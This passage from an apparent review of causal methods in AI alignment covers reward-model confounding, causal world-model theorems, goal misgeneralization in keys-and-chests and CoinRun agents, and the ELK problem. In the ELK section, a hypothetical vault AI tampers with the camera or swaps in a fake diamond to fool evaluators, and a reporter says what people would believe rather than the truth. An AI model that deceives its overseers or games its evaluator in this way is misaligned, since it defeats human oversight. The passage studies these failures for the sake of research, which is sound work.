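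A second theorem removes the need for a proxy by using differences between raters. Suppose one rater's judgements depend on correctness, clarity and length, and another's on correctness, clarity and politeness. The theorem shows that a learner can recover the group of variables they share, here correctness and clarity. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of the latent variables, and that the possible weights vary in at least as many independent directions as there are variables. It also works with numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

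The shared variables are the right ones only if every rater cares about all the true causes and no nuisance variable influences all the raters. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that if all the raters like long answers, length is indistinguishable from a true cause. More raters with the same bias would not help, because their shared error is part of what the reward model is trained to predict.

Their experiments test only the version with a known proxy. On synthetic data, the recovered variables matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.83. In an experiment on text, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers more often in the training data than in the test sets. The method's accuracy on its worst test set was 63%, against 47% for an ordinary reward model and 49% for random scores. This is a clear improvement, but 63% is still poor, and the researchers did not train a language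 model against the resulting reward model.

### New texts and new users

Human preferences also differ for legitimate reasons, and a reward model has to predict new people's choices between new texts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out assumptions that would justify such predictions. It treats the texts shown to a rater as the treatment, like the drug in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome.

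The first assumption is that the recorded choice is the one this rater would make when shown these texts. The second, unconfoundedness, is that a person's preferences are unrelated to which texts they see. The third, positivity, is that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. No dataset could come close to covering every possible text. Two weaker conditions therefore replace positivity. Latent sufficiency means that a limited set of features determines the reward, and latent positivity means that every combination of these features can occur. A reward model can then predict the response to a new text from responses to earlier texts with the same features.

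Latent positivity can nearly fail even when every feature affects the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback's ratings to define the true reward as ¼ · truthfulness + ¾ · instruction-following. They varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training data, then tested on new texts where the correlation was either the same or negative.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
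|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is realistic. Both features cause the reward, but the reward model still has to learn how much weight to give each. For example, an answer rated 5 for truthfulness and 2 for instruction-following has a true reward of 2.75, and an answer rated 1 and 4 has a true reward of 3.25. A model that weighted the features equally would give them 3.5 and 2.5, reversing the order. If the two ratings nearly always rise and fall together, few comparisons reveal this mistake.

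Unconfoundedness fails when people write their own prompts. Suppose medical experts prefer technical answers 80% of the time and other users 20% of the time, and experts write 90% of the specialised questions. Technical answers to these questions then win 74% of comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A reward model trained on these comparisons will favour a technical answer even when the same question comes from a worried patient, who probably wants a plain one.

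Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The two groups had written different kinds of prompt. An augmented version adds artificial labels so that every pair of answers is judged on both aims. The researchers could therefore vary how often a rater's aim matched the type of prompt, and they gave the reward model each rater's aim as an input.

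When aim and prompt type always matched in training, all three designs tested scored below 55% on mismatched cases, such as judging helpfulness on a prompt meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Accuracy improved as mismatched examples became more common. It also helped to learn one shared representation of the text, with a separate output for each aim, and to train that representation against an adversary that predicts the aim. The purpose of this adversary is clearer than that of CausalRM's, because it removes information about a label that the designers have identified as a source of confounding.

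Real datasets rarely record what a rater was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for their reasons, and they consider randomly assigned prompts the gold standard. If equal numbers of experts and other users judged the same specialised questions, they would prefer technical answers in 50% of comparisons instead of 74%. The 50% figure is free of confounding, but it averages over two groups who want different things, so the reward model would still need information about who is asking.

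## Language models that may already represent the causal variables

Crome took its causal attributes from Gemini, which already had usable concepts of factuality and relevance. This gives some reason to hope that capable models already represent the causal variables designers need. A system that copes with new conditions must somehow keep track of what causes what. If only the right causal model makes this possible, then every sufficiently capable system has one. Designers would then only have to locate the variable they care about inside the system and attach the goal to it, rather than recover hidden causes from raw data.

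Some evidence supports this view. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its activations (the numbers its layers compute) encoded the state of the board. When they altered this encoding, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for boards unlike any in training. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) discuss this case and prove a theorem that gives the hopeful view more general support.

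### What robustness to every shift requires

The theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment can shift through interventions that set a variable to a constant, add a fixed amount to it or flip it, and through random mixtures of these. The agent receives a description of each shift. If it makes the best decision under every such shift, its decisions almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility. If it has some regret, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to the regret when it is small, and weak causal links may be missing.

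The proof uses the shifts at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a pavement will be slippery and wins one point if it is right. Rain makes the pavement slippery with probability 0.8, and an observer wants to recover this number from the bets. The observer tells the agent that someone will dry the pavement with probability q, and that otherwise it will rain. The pavement is then slippery with probability 0.8(1 − q), so the agent stops betting on "slippery" when q reaches 0.375 and this probability falls to 0.5. The observer calculates 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.34 and q = 0.41, and the estimate will lie between 0.76 and 0.84.

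The theorem shows that a sufficiently robust agent has a causal model, but the robustness it requires is demanding. The CoinRun agent failed when somebody moved the coin, so the theorem implies nothing about what that agent represents. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will produce a robust agent. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, so by their theorem such an agent can't be robust to every shift.

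Richens and Everitt assume a set of variables that includes all common causes. The agent doesn't have to observe them all, but the observer must be able to specify interventions on them. In the example, the observer had the concepts of rain and slipperiness before asking the first question. The procedure finds the relations among variables that somebody can name, but it doesn't solve how to pick those variables out of pixels or tokens. It is also limited to causes of the utility, so a greenhouse controller whose utility is low electricity use need not model soil moisture.

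The observer must also know the agent's utility to work out from its bets what it expects to happen. If a correct bet on "slippery" won two points instead of one, the agent would make that bet whenever the probability exceeded one third. A switch at q = 0.375 would then mean that rain makes the pavement slippery with probability 0.53, not 0.8.

Finally, the agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility. Betting on the weather meets this condition, unlike turning on a sprinkler. Richens and Everitt expect the result to hold without this restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that claims this in its title.

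### Agents that can achieve many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goal instead. Here the agent acts repeatedly, and its actions do change the environment. A world model is a set of estimates of how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. A goal can require up to n subgoals in sequence, and the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

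√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof is based on which option an agent attempts when it can satisfy a goal in either of two ways. In a simplified version, a robot will press a button ten times, and each press turns on a light with probability 0.3. A competent robot choosing between "at least three flashes" and "at most two" picks the first. If the choice is between "at least four" and "at most three", it picks the second. Together, these choices show that ten presses should produce about three flashes.

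With δ = 0.1, the error for a transition of probability 0.2 is at most 0.084 with 51 subgoals and at most 0.042 with 201. But for a transition of probability 0.001, the bound with 51 subgoals is 0.0067, more than six times the probability. An agent can therefore achieve most of its goals without having learned about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not have learned a world model.

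Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered model. The model was still fairly accurate on average, and its accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to lift this restriction. The theorem also shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than coping with new environments. If two variables change together at each step because one causes the other, an agent can plan well from the transition probabilities without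 knowing which is the cause. If somebody intervened on one of them, the agent would need to know which is the cause.

### Finding a concept among the activations

Both theorems start from named variables or states, but a language model receives tokens. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) ask when a learner can recover a chosen concept from such data without recovering every latent variable. They define a simple concept as a direction a in the space of representations. An example with representation z has the concept to degree ⟨a, z⟩, a weighted sum of the numbers in z. The mixing function only has to be smooth and reversible.

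The learner needs an unfiltered dataset and others filtered for particular values of the concepts, such as images of dark red objects. The filtering can be noisy. Suppose one dataset is filtered for a truthfulness of 1 and another for 0, both with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The logarithm of the ratio of their densities at any example is then ⟨a, z⟩ plus a constant. Everything else about the examples cancels, as it did when the greenhouse learner compared photographs taken under two heating schedules.

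Under mild assumptions, recovering n simple concepts takes only n + 2 datasets, even if the representation has thousands of dimensions. The order, scale and zero point of the concepts remain unknown, and the learner learns nothing about directions that nobody filtered for. The general theorems on interventions leave more ambiguity, because they allow nonlinear rescaling. A controller that maximises the average of a linearly rescaled moisture reading makes the same choices as one that uses the true moisture, provided the rescaling doesn't reverse the scale.

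The method's important assumptions are that the concept is linear in some representation and that somebody can filter data by it. To filter for truth, that person must be able to judge what is true. If they filter by what sounds true, the method will recover "sounds true" instead of "is true".

Rajendran and colleagues apply these ideas to LLaMA, a language model from Meta. An existing technique steers a model towards truthful answers by adding a fixed vector to its activations. They replace the vector with a matrix, which lets the adjustment depend on the activations. In preliminary experiments, this improved the model's answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. However, they assume, citing earlier experiments, that the pretrained model already represents truth linearly. The better answers are consistent with this assumption but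 do not prove it.

### What accurate prediction leaves open

Two language models that make the same predictions can represent the text with different numbers. In a typical model, the probability of the next token depends on products of numbers that represent the text and numbers that represent the token. As with the greenhouse learner's encoder and predictor, applying any invertible matrix to the text's numbers and undoing it in the tokens' numbers leaves all the predictions unchanged. A concept that is a weighted sum of the text's numbers is still a weighted sum of the new numbers, with different weights. The angle between two concepts can change, so the predictions don't determine it.

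According to *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026), Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied which properties are shared by the representations of models that make identical predictions. The comparison requires the predictions to match exactly, which is unlikely for two separately trained models.

Cai and Shi show that a model trained to fill in masked parts of texts can have a very small training error and still get the overall proportions of different kinds of text badly wrong. Suppose half the texts are computer code and half are prose, but the model's learned distribution is 90% code. If training always leaves plenty of text visible, the visible part reveals which kind it is, so the mistake hardly affects the model's predictions. For example, a passage that is code with probability 0.9999 gets a probability of 0.99999 instead. The training error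 from this mistake can therefore shrink exponentially with the amount of visible text. Masking nearly all the text in some examples exposes the mistake.

Next-token training on complete documents differs because the model makes its first prediction without context. The same mistake then adds 0.51 nats (a unit of prediction error) per document. In a 1,000-token document, this is only 0.0005 nats per token, so a model could make the mistake and still have a very good average score.

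*Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses an extra assumption to choose among representations that explain the data equally well. This assumption, called causal minimality, is that the true causal model is the simplest one that fits, here the one with sparse connections between concepts. The paper treats a high-level concept as an effect of its parts. For example, a bicycle is a particular arrangement of wheels, frame and handlebars. If the image contains full information about the concepts and other conditions hold, each learned variable corresponds to exactly one true concept, up to order and an invertible rescaling. In experiments, sparsity constraints on text-to-image models produced concept graphs whose concepts could be used to steer the images.

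The theorem relies mainly on the assumption that the true graph is sparse. The simplest graph can be the wrong one, as when the greenhouse learner removed an arrow by storing only the part of moisture that heating doesn't explain. A preference for simple graphs helps only when the true concepts satisfy the theorem's conditions, and nobody can check this directly for a model trained on billions of images or texts. The recovered variables may also be nonlinear rescalings of the true ones, so a controller that maximised one of them could choose the wrong gamble.

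### Assumptions behind interpretability claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour through its internal computations, and they often make causal claims about what they find. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers making such claims should state the assumptions needed for the evidence to establish them. They distinguish stating these assumptions from validation, which shows that an explanation fits the model's behaviour.

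| Method | Typical evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching: copy activations from one run into another | The output changes | The effect travels through the proposed pathway and no other |
| Sparse autoencoder: split activations into many features, few of them active at once | Turning up a feature changes behaviour | The features are the model's own units, not one of many possible divisions |
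| Probing with ablation: find where a concept seems to be stored, then remove it | Removal changes behaviour | The concept is stored there, and the removal is complete |

These assumptions have failed in practice. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues patched what seemed to be the right direction for a known feature and got the expected change, but another direction at right angles to it produced the same change. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in the larger one were missing from the smaller one. If the features were the model's basic units, they should not depend so much on the autoencoder's size.

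A direction that makes a language model answer more truthfully might represent truth, or it might represent the style of an encyclopaedia. Either would improve the answers to most questions. Testing the direction on questions that encyclopaedias get wrong would show which one it represents.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. They examined ten papers and found that six discussed some assumptions, but none had a section on identification assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as venue and year, so they could not have seen one in the main text. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The audits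 are weak evidence about how common the problem is, but Lin and Liu's argument doesn't depend on that, because a causal claim needs assumptions whether or not papers usually state them.

### Causal discovery from statements about correlations

Another way to use a language model's causal knowledge is to ask the model directly. Corr2Cause, a benchmark by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, tests whether models can work out if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated and which are independent. GPT-4's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false positives, was 29.1 out of 100. Fine-tuned models did much better, but their performance collapsed when the researchers renamed the variables.

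Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that this failure is fundamental. They prove that a certain kind of predictor can't give very different scores to two similar inputs. The difference is at most

B · κ · √(2δ),

where B limits the size of the predictor's weights, κ limits the size of its features, and δ measures how dissimilar the inputs' features are. With B = 10 and κ = 1, the difference is at most 2 when δ = 0.02 and 0.2 when δ = 0.0002. Descriptions of large causal graphs can be almost identical word for word and still require different answers, so Roy and Parbhoo conclude that fine-tuning and prompting must fail as graphs grow.

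The inequality is sound, but it applies to language models only if they are predictors of this kind. Roy and Parbhoo assume that fine-tuning leaves a model's features almost unchanged and that B stays bounded. If training does change the features, it can move the features of two similar texts far apart, and the bound no longer prevents the model from distinguishing them.

Their main example also concerns a different limit. They compare the chain V1 → V2 → V3 with the fork V1 ← V2 → V3, which imply the same correlations and independences. The paper calls the two graphs observationally equivalent in one place and denies this in another. The graphs are equivalent, so no learner can use a list of correlations to tell them apart, whatever its features. An intervention could distinguish them, because setting V1 changes V3 in the chain but not in the fork.

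Roy and Parbhoo propose a program that keeps several candidate graphs. It repeatedly asks a language model questions such as "Does V3 change if someone sets V1?" and uses the answers to update the probability of each graph. But nobody actually sets V1, and the language model answers from the same list of correlations, which can't distinguish the chain from the fork. The convergence theorem assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time, and this assumption supplies the missing information.

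The theorem also guarantees less about speed than it appears to. With eight candidate graphs and answers that are wrong 10% of the time, its formula gives one round, but it guarantees only a 20% chance of having found the right graph by then. In the experiments, most models needed 8 to 12 rounds.

The program did raise the F1 score of one language model, GLM-5.1, on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2 without further training, slightly above the 92.0 of a fine-tuned model. Breaking the problem into small questions and leaving the bookkeeping to a program may explain much of this gain. Roy and Parbhoo also built a benchmark with 7 to 24 variables, on which the fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 35.1% for the largest graphs, against 79.8% for their program. These results are harder to interpret because the correct answer to every question in the benchmark is "no", so a program that always output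 "no" would score 100%. The benchmark can't be used to measure whether a method finds causes that exist.

Language models can learn more than correlations because their training texts also report the results of experiments. Roy and Parbhoo cite work by Cheng Zhang and colleagues, who found that language models can retrieve causal relations they have memorised but fail to infer new ones from statistical evidence. This is consistent with Crome's success with familiar attributes such as factuality, but it suggests that language models may be less useful to a designer who needs a variable that nobody has written about.

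### Knowing the right variable without pursuing it

Even if designers established that a system represents the right variable, that would not show that the system pursues it. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse of their theorem, that a good causal model is enough to make good decisions for any utility that depends on the model's variables. An agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the wall could therefore use the same accurate model of coins, walls and monsters equally well.

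Behaviour might show this, but behaviour depends on both the goal and the world model. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older procedures. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each procedure requires two of the three, and an observer who only watches a system act has at most the policy.

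Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much an observer can predict about a system's decisions even when the observer knows its goal. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to a world model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They then ask which decisions the observer can rule out after an intervention.

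In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the chance of a good outcome also depends on blood pressure. Some new patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at one level. Two world models make the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions for these patients.

| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
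| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment 1, and an AI with the second would give them treatment 0. The observer can't tell from the training data which model the AI has. Across all the models that fit the data, the AI's estimate of treatment 1's advantage could be as low as −0.4 or as high as 0.8.

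More relevant training data would help. Suppose 90% of training patients had that blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 worked 95% of the time and treatment 0 worked 30% of the time. The advantage of treatment 1 would then be at least 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.485 in every model that fits, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. Observing the AI in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that no amount of training data can rule out any decision if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what.

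They also consider an AI that has adopted a proxy for the intended utility. An observer who knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the intended utility can't predict anything about the AI's choices in new conditions. But if the proxy is good in at least 90% of the training cases where the real outcome is good, the lower bound on the advantage of treatment 1 is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64, where 0.4 is the share of training cases that had both the relevant blood pressure and a good outcome under treatment 1. The lower bound is −0.4 when the AI pursues the real outcome.

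The same formula shows why the original CoinRun levels reveal so little. In training, reaching the wall was a perfect proxy for getting the coin, so the 0.9 becomes 1. But no training level had the coin away from the wall, so the 0.4 becomes 0. The bound is then −1, its value when the observer has no data.

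## Keys and chests: a true cause of reward that is not the goal

In CoinRun, reaching the end of the level brought reward only because the coin was there. Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which the agent pursued something that did cause its reward.

### More chests than keys, then the reverse

The game, an idea credited to Matthew Barnett, is a maze containing keys and locked chests. The agent picks up any key it comes across. When it reaches a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. It sees the maze as pixels, with the keys it is carrying shown in the top right corner.

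The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent needed only half the keys in a test level, but it routinely collected all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues describe its apparent goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They don't report how often it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, or how often it tried to reach the ones in its inventory. Its average reward was much lower than in training, but this is only a rough measure of the failure, because the number of chests that could be opened may also have differed.

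### Why keys pass every test in training

Let K be the number of keys the agent collects and C the number of chests it can reach. If each chest is worth one point and the agent uses its keys whenever it can, then

reward = min(K, C),

the smaller of the two numbers.

| Keys | Chests | Reward | Reward with one more key | Reward with one more chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

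In a level like the one in the first row, giving the agent an extra key would raise its reward by one. Keys are therefore a cause of reward, not just correlated with it. They come before the goal in the causal chain, unlike an evaluator's approval, which comes between the goal and the reward.

The effect of a key doesn't change during a training level either. Suppose there are three keys and six chests. Opening a chest uses up one of each, so there are always three more chests than keys left. Every key the agent finds in training therefore lets it open one more chest.

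Invariant causal prediction would also select keys if given the numbers of keys and chests as columns. Suppose one environment has twice as many chests as keys and another has three times as many, the average number of keys differs between them, and the agent collects every key. The number of chests alone fails the test, because the reward is half that number in one environment and a third of it in the other. The empty subset fails because the average reward differs. Keys alone pass, and so do keys and chests together, so the method returns keys, the only variable in both subsets. This is correct, since keys are a direct cause of reward. The number of chests is also a cause, but it never makes a difference in these environments.

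The full mechanism, reward = min(K, C), is invariant across all possible levels. The learner has seen only levels with more chests than keys, where the mechanism reduces to reward = K. This simpler rule passes every intervention test within the support of the training data, but with ten keys and three chests it predicts a reward of 10 instead of 3. Bing and colleagues' proof that the true mechanism is the only robust predictor avoids this problem by assuming interventions that set the inputs to every possible value, which would include levels with more keys than chests.

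### Extending a function beyond its data

*A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) studies when a learner can still predict a target after an intervention on its inputs. For a broad class of interventions that keep the inputs within the training support, the learner can do this if the data determine the causal function on that support.

They prove that generalisation is impossible if the interventions go outside the support and the causal function could be any continuous function. For any predictor and any number c, some causal function fits the training data perfectly but makes the predictor's worst-case squared error at least c higher than the best achievable. More data from the same support would not help, because the result holds even if the learner knows the function exactly within the support.

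Generalisation becomes possible if any two candidate functions that agree on the training support must agree everywhere. Linear functions usually satisfy this condition, and so do smooth functions that continue in a straight line beyond the edge of the support. NILE, a practical method from Christiansen and colleagues, relies on the straight-line assumption. For keys and chests, however, a straight-line continuation gives the wrong rule, "reward = K". The true function bends where keys and chests are equal in number, which is outside the training support, so the training data would not show that the assumption is false.

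A weaker assumption is that the function has a maximum slope L. If the interventions also remove any hidden common influence on the inputs and the target, the excess in worst-case squared error is at most

4δ²L²,

where δ is the greatest distance from a new input to the support. The bound shows that a learner can extrapolate a little way with some confidence. In the game, L is 1. If we treat keys and chests as continuous quantities, a level with ten keys and three chests is 7.6 units from the nearest point where chests are twice as numerous as keys. The bound is then 231. The rule "reward = K" has an excess squared error of only 49 in that level, so a limit on the slope doesn't rule it out.

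A learner that kept both "reward = K" and "reward = min(K, C)" as hypotheses could ask for help in the first level with surplus keys. But if it kept every continuous function that fits the training data, it would have to ask in almost every situation outside the support of that data. *Goal Misgeneralization* warns that requiring all hypotheses to agree may be too conservative.

### A wrong prediction or a wrong goal

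In a level with ten keys and three chests, an agent that expects the tenth key to open another chest is wrong about how the game works. Another agent could understand the game perfectly and still value keys for their own sake. The table compares these agents in that level, ignoring the time it takes to collect keys.

| Agent | Chests it expects to open with ten keys | What it values | Keys it collects |
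|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 3 | Opened chests | 3 |
| Wrong about the mechanism | 10 | Opened chests | 10 |
| Values the means | 3 | Opened chests and keys | 10 |

The two faulty agents behave identically but need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan using a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. A better world model makes such an agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the agent may get better at pursuing the wrong goal. Teaching an agent that chests run out would correct the wrong prediction, but an agent that values keys would still collect them.

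Langosco and colleagues classify the agent's behaviour as pursuit of an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a means. Their experiment shows that the agent kept pursuing keys after they stopped being useful, but it can't show whether the agent had the wrong prediction, the wrong goal or both. Chasing the keys shown in the inventory display looks more like an attraction to keys than a miscalculation about chests. However, the agent would rarely have carried many spare keys in training, so it may have mistaken the display for part of the maze.

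The agent may also have had neither predictions nor values in any rich sense. Its network had no memory and may have learned only to move towards things that look like keys. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* covers this case too, because it requires only that the agent behave consistently with a goal, not that it represent the goal internally or want to pursue it.

Researchers could test the agent's critic, which estimates future reward, by putting the agent in a level with three chests and checking whether the estimate rises when the agent picks up a fourth key. A rise would suggest that the critic's prediction is wrong. But in CoinRun, the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions learned different rules, so the result might not explain the agent's choices.

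### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* describes another agent that kept collecting an item after it had stopped being useful. The agent moves around a 14 × 14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple is worth one point, and running into a monster without a shield loses one point. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields are therefore useful only while monsters remain.

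The researchers trained one group of agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and then tested them for 200 steps. The agents often destroyed all the monsters, which took them outside the support of their training data. They still collected some apples, but fewer than they could have, because they kept collecting shields. This is the same structure as keys and chests, except that the agents' own success makes the shields useless.

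Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered grids without monsters. They behaved almost identically to agents trained on the full 200 steps, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Including these situations in training therefore prevented the excess shield collection. The result doesn't show whether the original agents had expected more monsters or had come to value shields, because the longer episodes would discourage both errors.

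### Would a different mix of levels help?

Langosco and colleagues did not vary the ratio of keys to chests in training, but the formula shows which variations could help. Levels with one key for every ten chests and levels with nine keys for every ten chests both fit "reward = K". Only levels with more keys than chests show where reward stops equalling K. Christiansen and colleagues describe data augmentation as a way to enlarge the support, and adding such levels would do that. This could correct the wrong prediction, but only if the designers thought to include levels with more keys than chests.

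Even then, ordinary training might give the agent little incentive to leave surplus keys alone. The agents in the original experiment discounted reward by 0.1% per step. Suppose a level has ten keys and three chests, and an agent spends ten steps collecting each of the seven surplus keys before it opens the last chest. The 70-step delay reduces the value of that chest from 1 point to 0.999⁷⁰ ≈ 0.93, so the agent loses only about 2% of its reward for the level. It would lose much more if the episode ended before it reached the chest, so a tight time limit would give it a stronger incentive to skip surplus keys.

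The same weakness affects the minimax-regret training that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose. A policy within 5% of the minimax-regret optimum could still collect all the surplus keys if doing so reduced its reward by only 2%. Their theorem limits the loss of reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent has stopped valuing keys.

An agent can also learn from situations it creates itself, but it may learn too late. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned a point for each tree it chopped and never stopped learning. While the agent was still bad at chopping, chopping faster earned more reward. The chance of a new tree appearing was about 22% with five trees standing, but one in a million with none. Once the agent became competent, it usually cut down every tree, and it learned to chop sustainably only after a long period of almost no reward. When the researchers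 made regrowth from zero trees impossible, the agent never recovered.

Levels with surplus keys would also penalize an agent that values keys, because collecting them delays its reward. But an agent that values keys only slightly would avoid this penalty by leaving them behind. A ten-step detour before the last chest reduces the agent's discounted reward by about 0.01 points, so an agent that values a key at 0.005 points would skip the detour and behave exactly like the intended agent in every such level. If deployment offered a machine that dispensed one useless key per step forever, the discounted total would be worth 5 points to this agent, so it would stay at the machine rather than leave to open three chests.

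*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a slight mistake of this kind can lead to the worst possible outcome. In its example, a common state is worth 0, an intermediate state is worth −1 and a final state is worth a large reward M. The agent has to pass through the intermediate state to reach the final one, which then returns it to the common state for a long wait. With M at 100 and an average wait of 1,000 steps, this cycle earns about 0.1 points per step. If the reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5 points, the agent scores higher on that function by staying there forever, and its true reward is then −1 per step.

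They define the mistake as mixing a state's reward with its value, meaning the future reward it leads to. In their example, any fixed degree of mixing produces the worst outcome if M is large enough and the wait is long enough. They don't prove this for other environments, but they expect similar problems wherever the rewarding states are hard to revisit and the useful intermediate ones are easy to stay in.

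People's choices can cause this mistake. A person comparing two short clips of the maze may prefer the one where the agent picks up a key, because the key will open a chest later. Marklund and colleagues show that a standard method, which assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip, can learn the value of each state as if it were the reward. An agent trained on this learned reward could do best by standing beside the last chest with a key and never opening it, since the state loses its value once the chest is open. Changing the ratio of keys to chests would not fix this, because the learned reward would still favour leaving the chest closed.

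## An answerer and its evaluator: the reward's nearest cause

A key leads to reward by opening a chest, so it comes before the goal in the causal chain. When people judge a system's answers, a rival goal comes after the intended one. The truth influences what the evaluator believes, and that belief determines the reward. A system trained this way may learn to say either what is true or what the evaluator will believe.

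*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem of training a system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. Researchers call this problem ELK. "Latent" here means that the knowledge concerns variables hidden from the people asking, though the system may know them well.

### The diamond and the camera

The example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. An AI system controls its many devices. For each possible plan, a predictor works out what the vault's camera will show. Another model, trained on human judgements, rates the predicted video, and the system carries out a plan that rates well. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera so that the video still looks fine.

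The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train it on situations that people fully understand, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and its attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about situations that people don't understand.

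Two different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The human simulator looks only at the video and the plan, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

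The translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly. But when the system finds a plan that fools people, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues think adding cameras and sensors is sensible, but they want a training method that works even if the system can fool all of them. They look for any plausible case in which a method fails, so they show that this training can produce a simulator, but not how often it would.

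### When the invariance test picks the verdict

The causal graph for judged answers is short:

truth → verdict → reward ← answer.

The verdict is the answer the evaluator believes is right. The reward is 1 if the system's answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

The following original calculation applies invariant causal prediction to this graph with made-up numbers. All questions have yes-or-no answers. The evaluator is always right in the first environment and wrong on 10% of items in the second.

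| Policy | Rewarded, first environment | Rewarded, second environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always match the truth | 100% | 90% |
| Always match the verdict | 100% | 100% |

To find the causes of reward, the method needs data from a system that is sometimes wrong. Suppose that 80% of its answers are true in each environment, regardless of whether the evaluator is right about the item. Let T be 1 if an answer matches the truth, and let V be 1 if it matches the verdict. The average reward is 0.80 in the first environment. In the second it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, because a false answer earns a reward when the evaluator makes the same mistake. The method tests four subsets:

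- The empty subset fails, because the average reward differs.
- T alone fails. A true answer earns 1 more than a false one on average in the first environment, but only 0.8 more in the second.
- V alone passes, because the reward equals V in both.
- T and V together pass, because T adds nothing once V is known.

The two accepted subsets share only V, so the method returns the verdict. This is correct, because the truth affects the reward only through the verdict. The method's theorem holds here, but a designer who used the output as the system's goal would choose the wrong goal.

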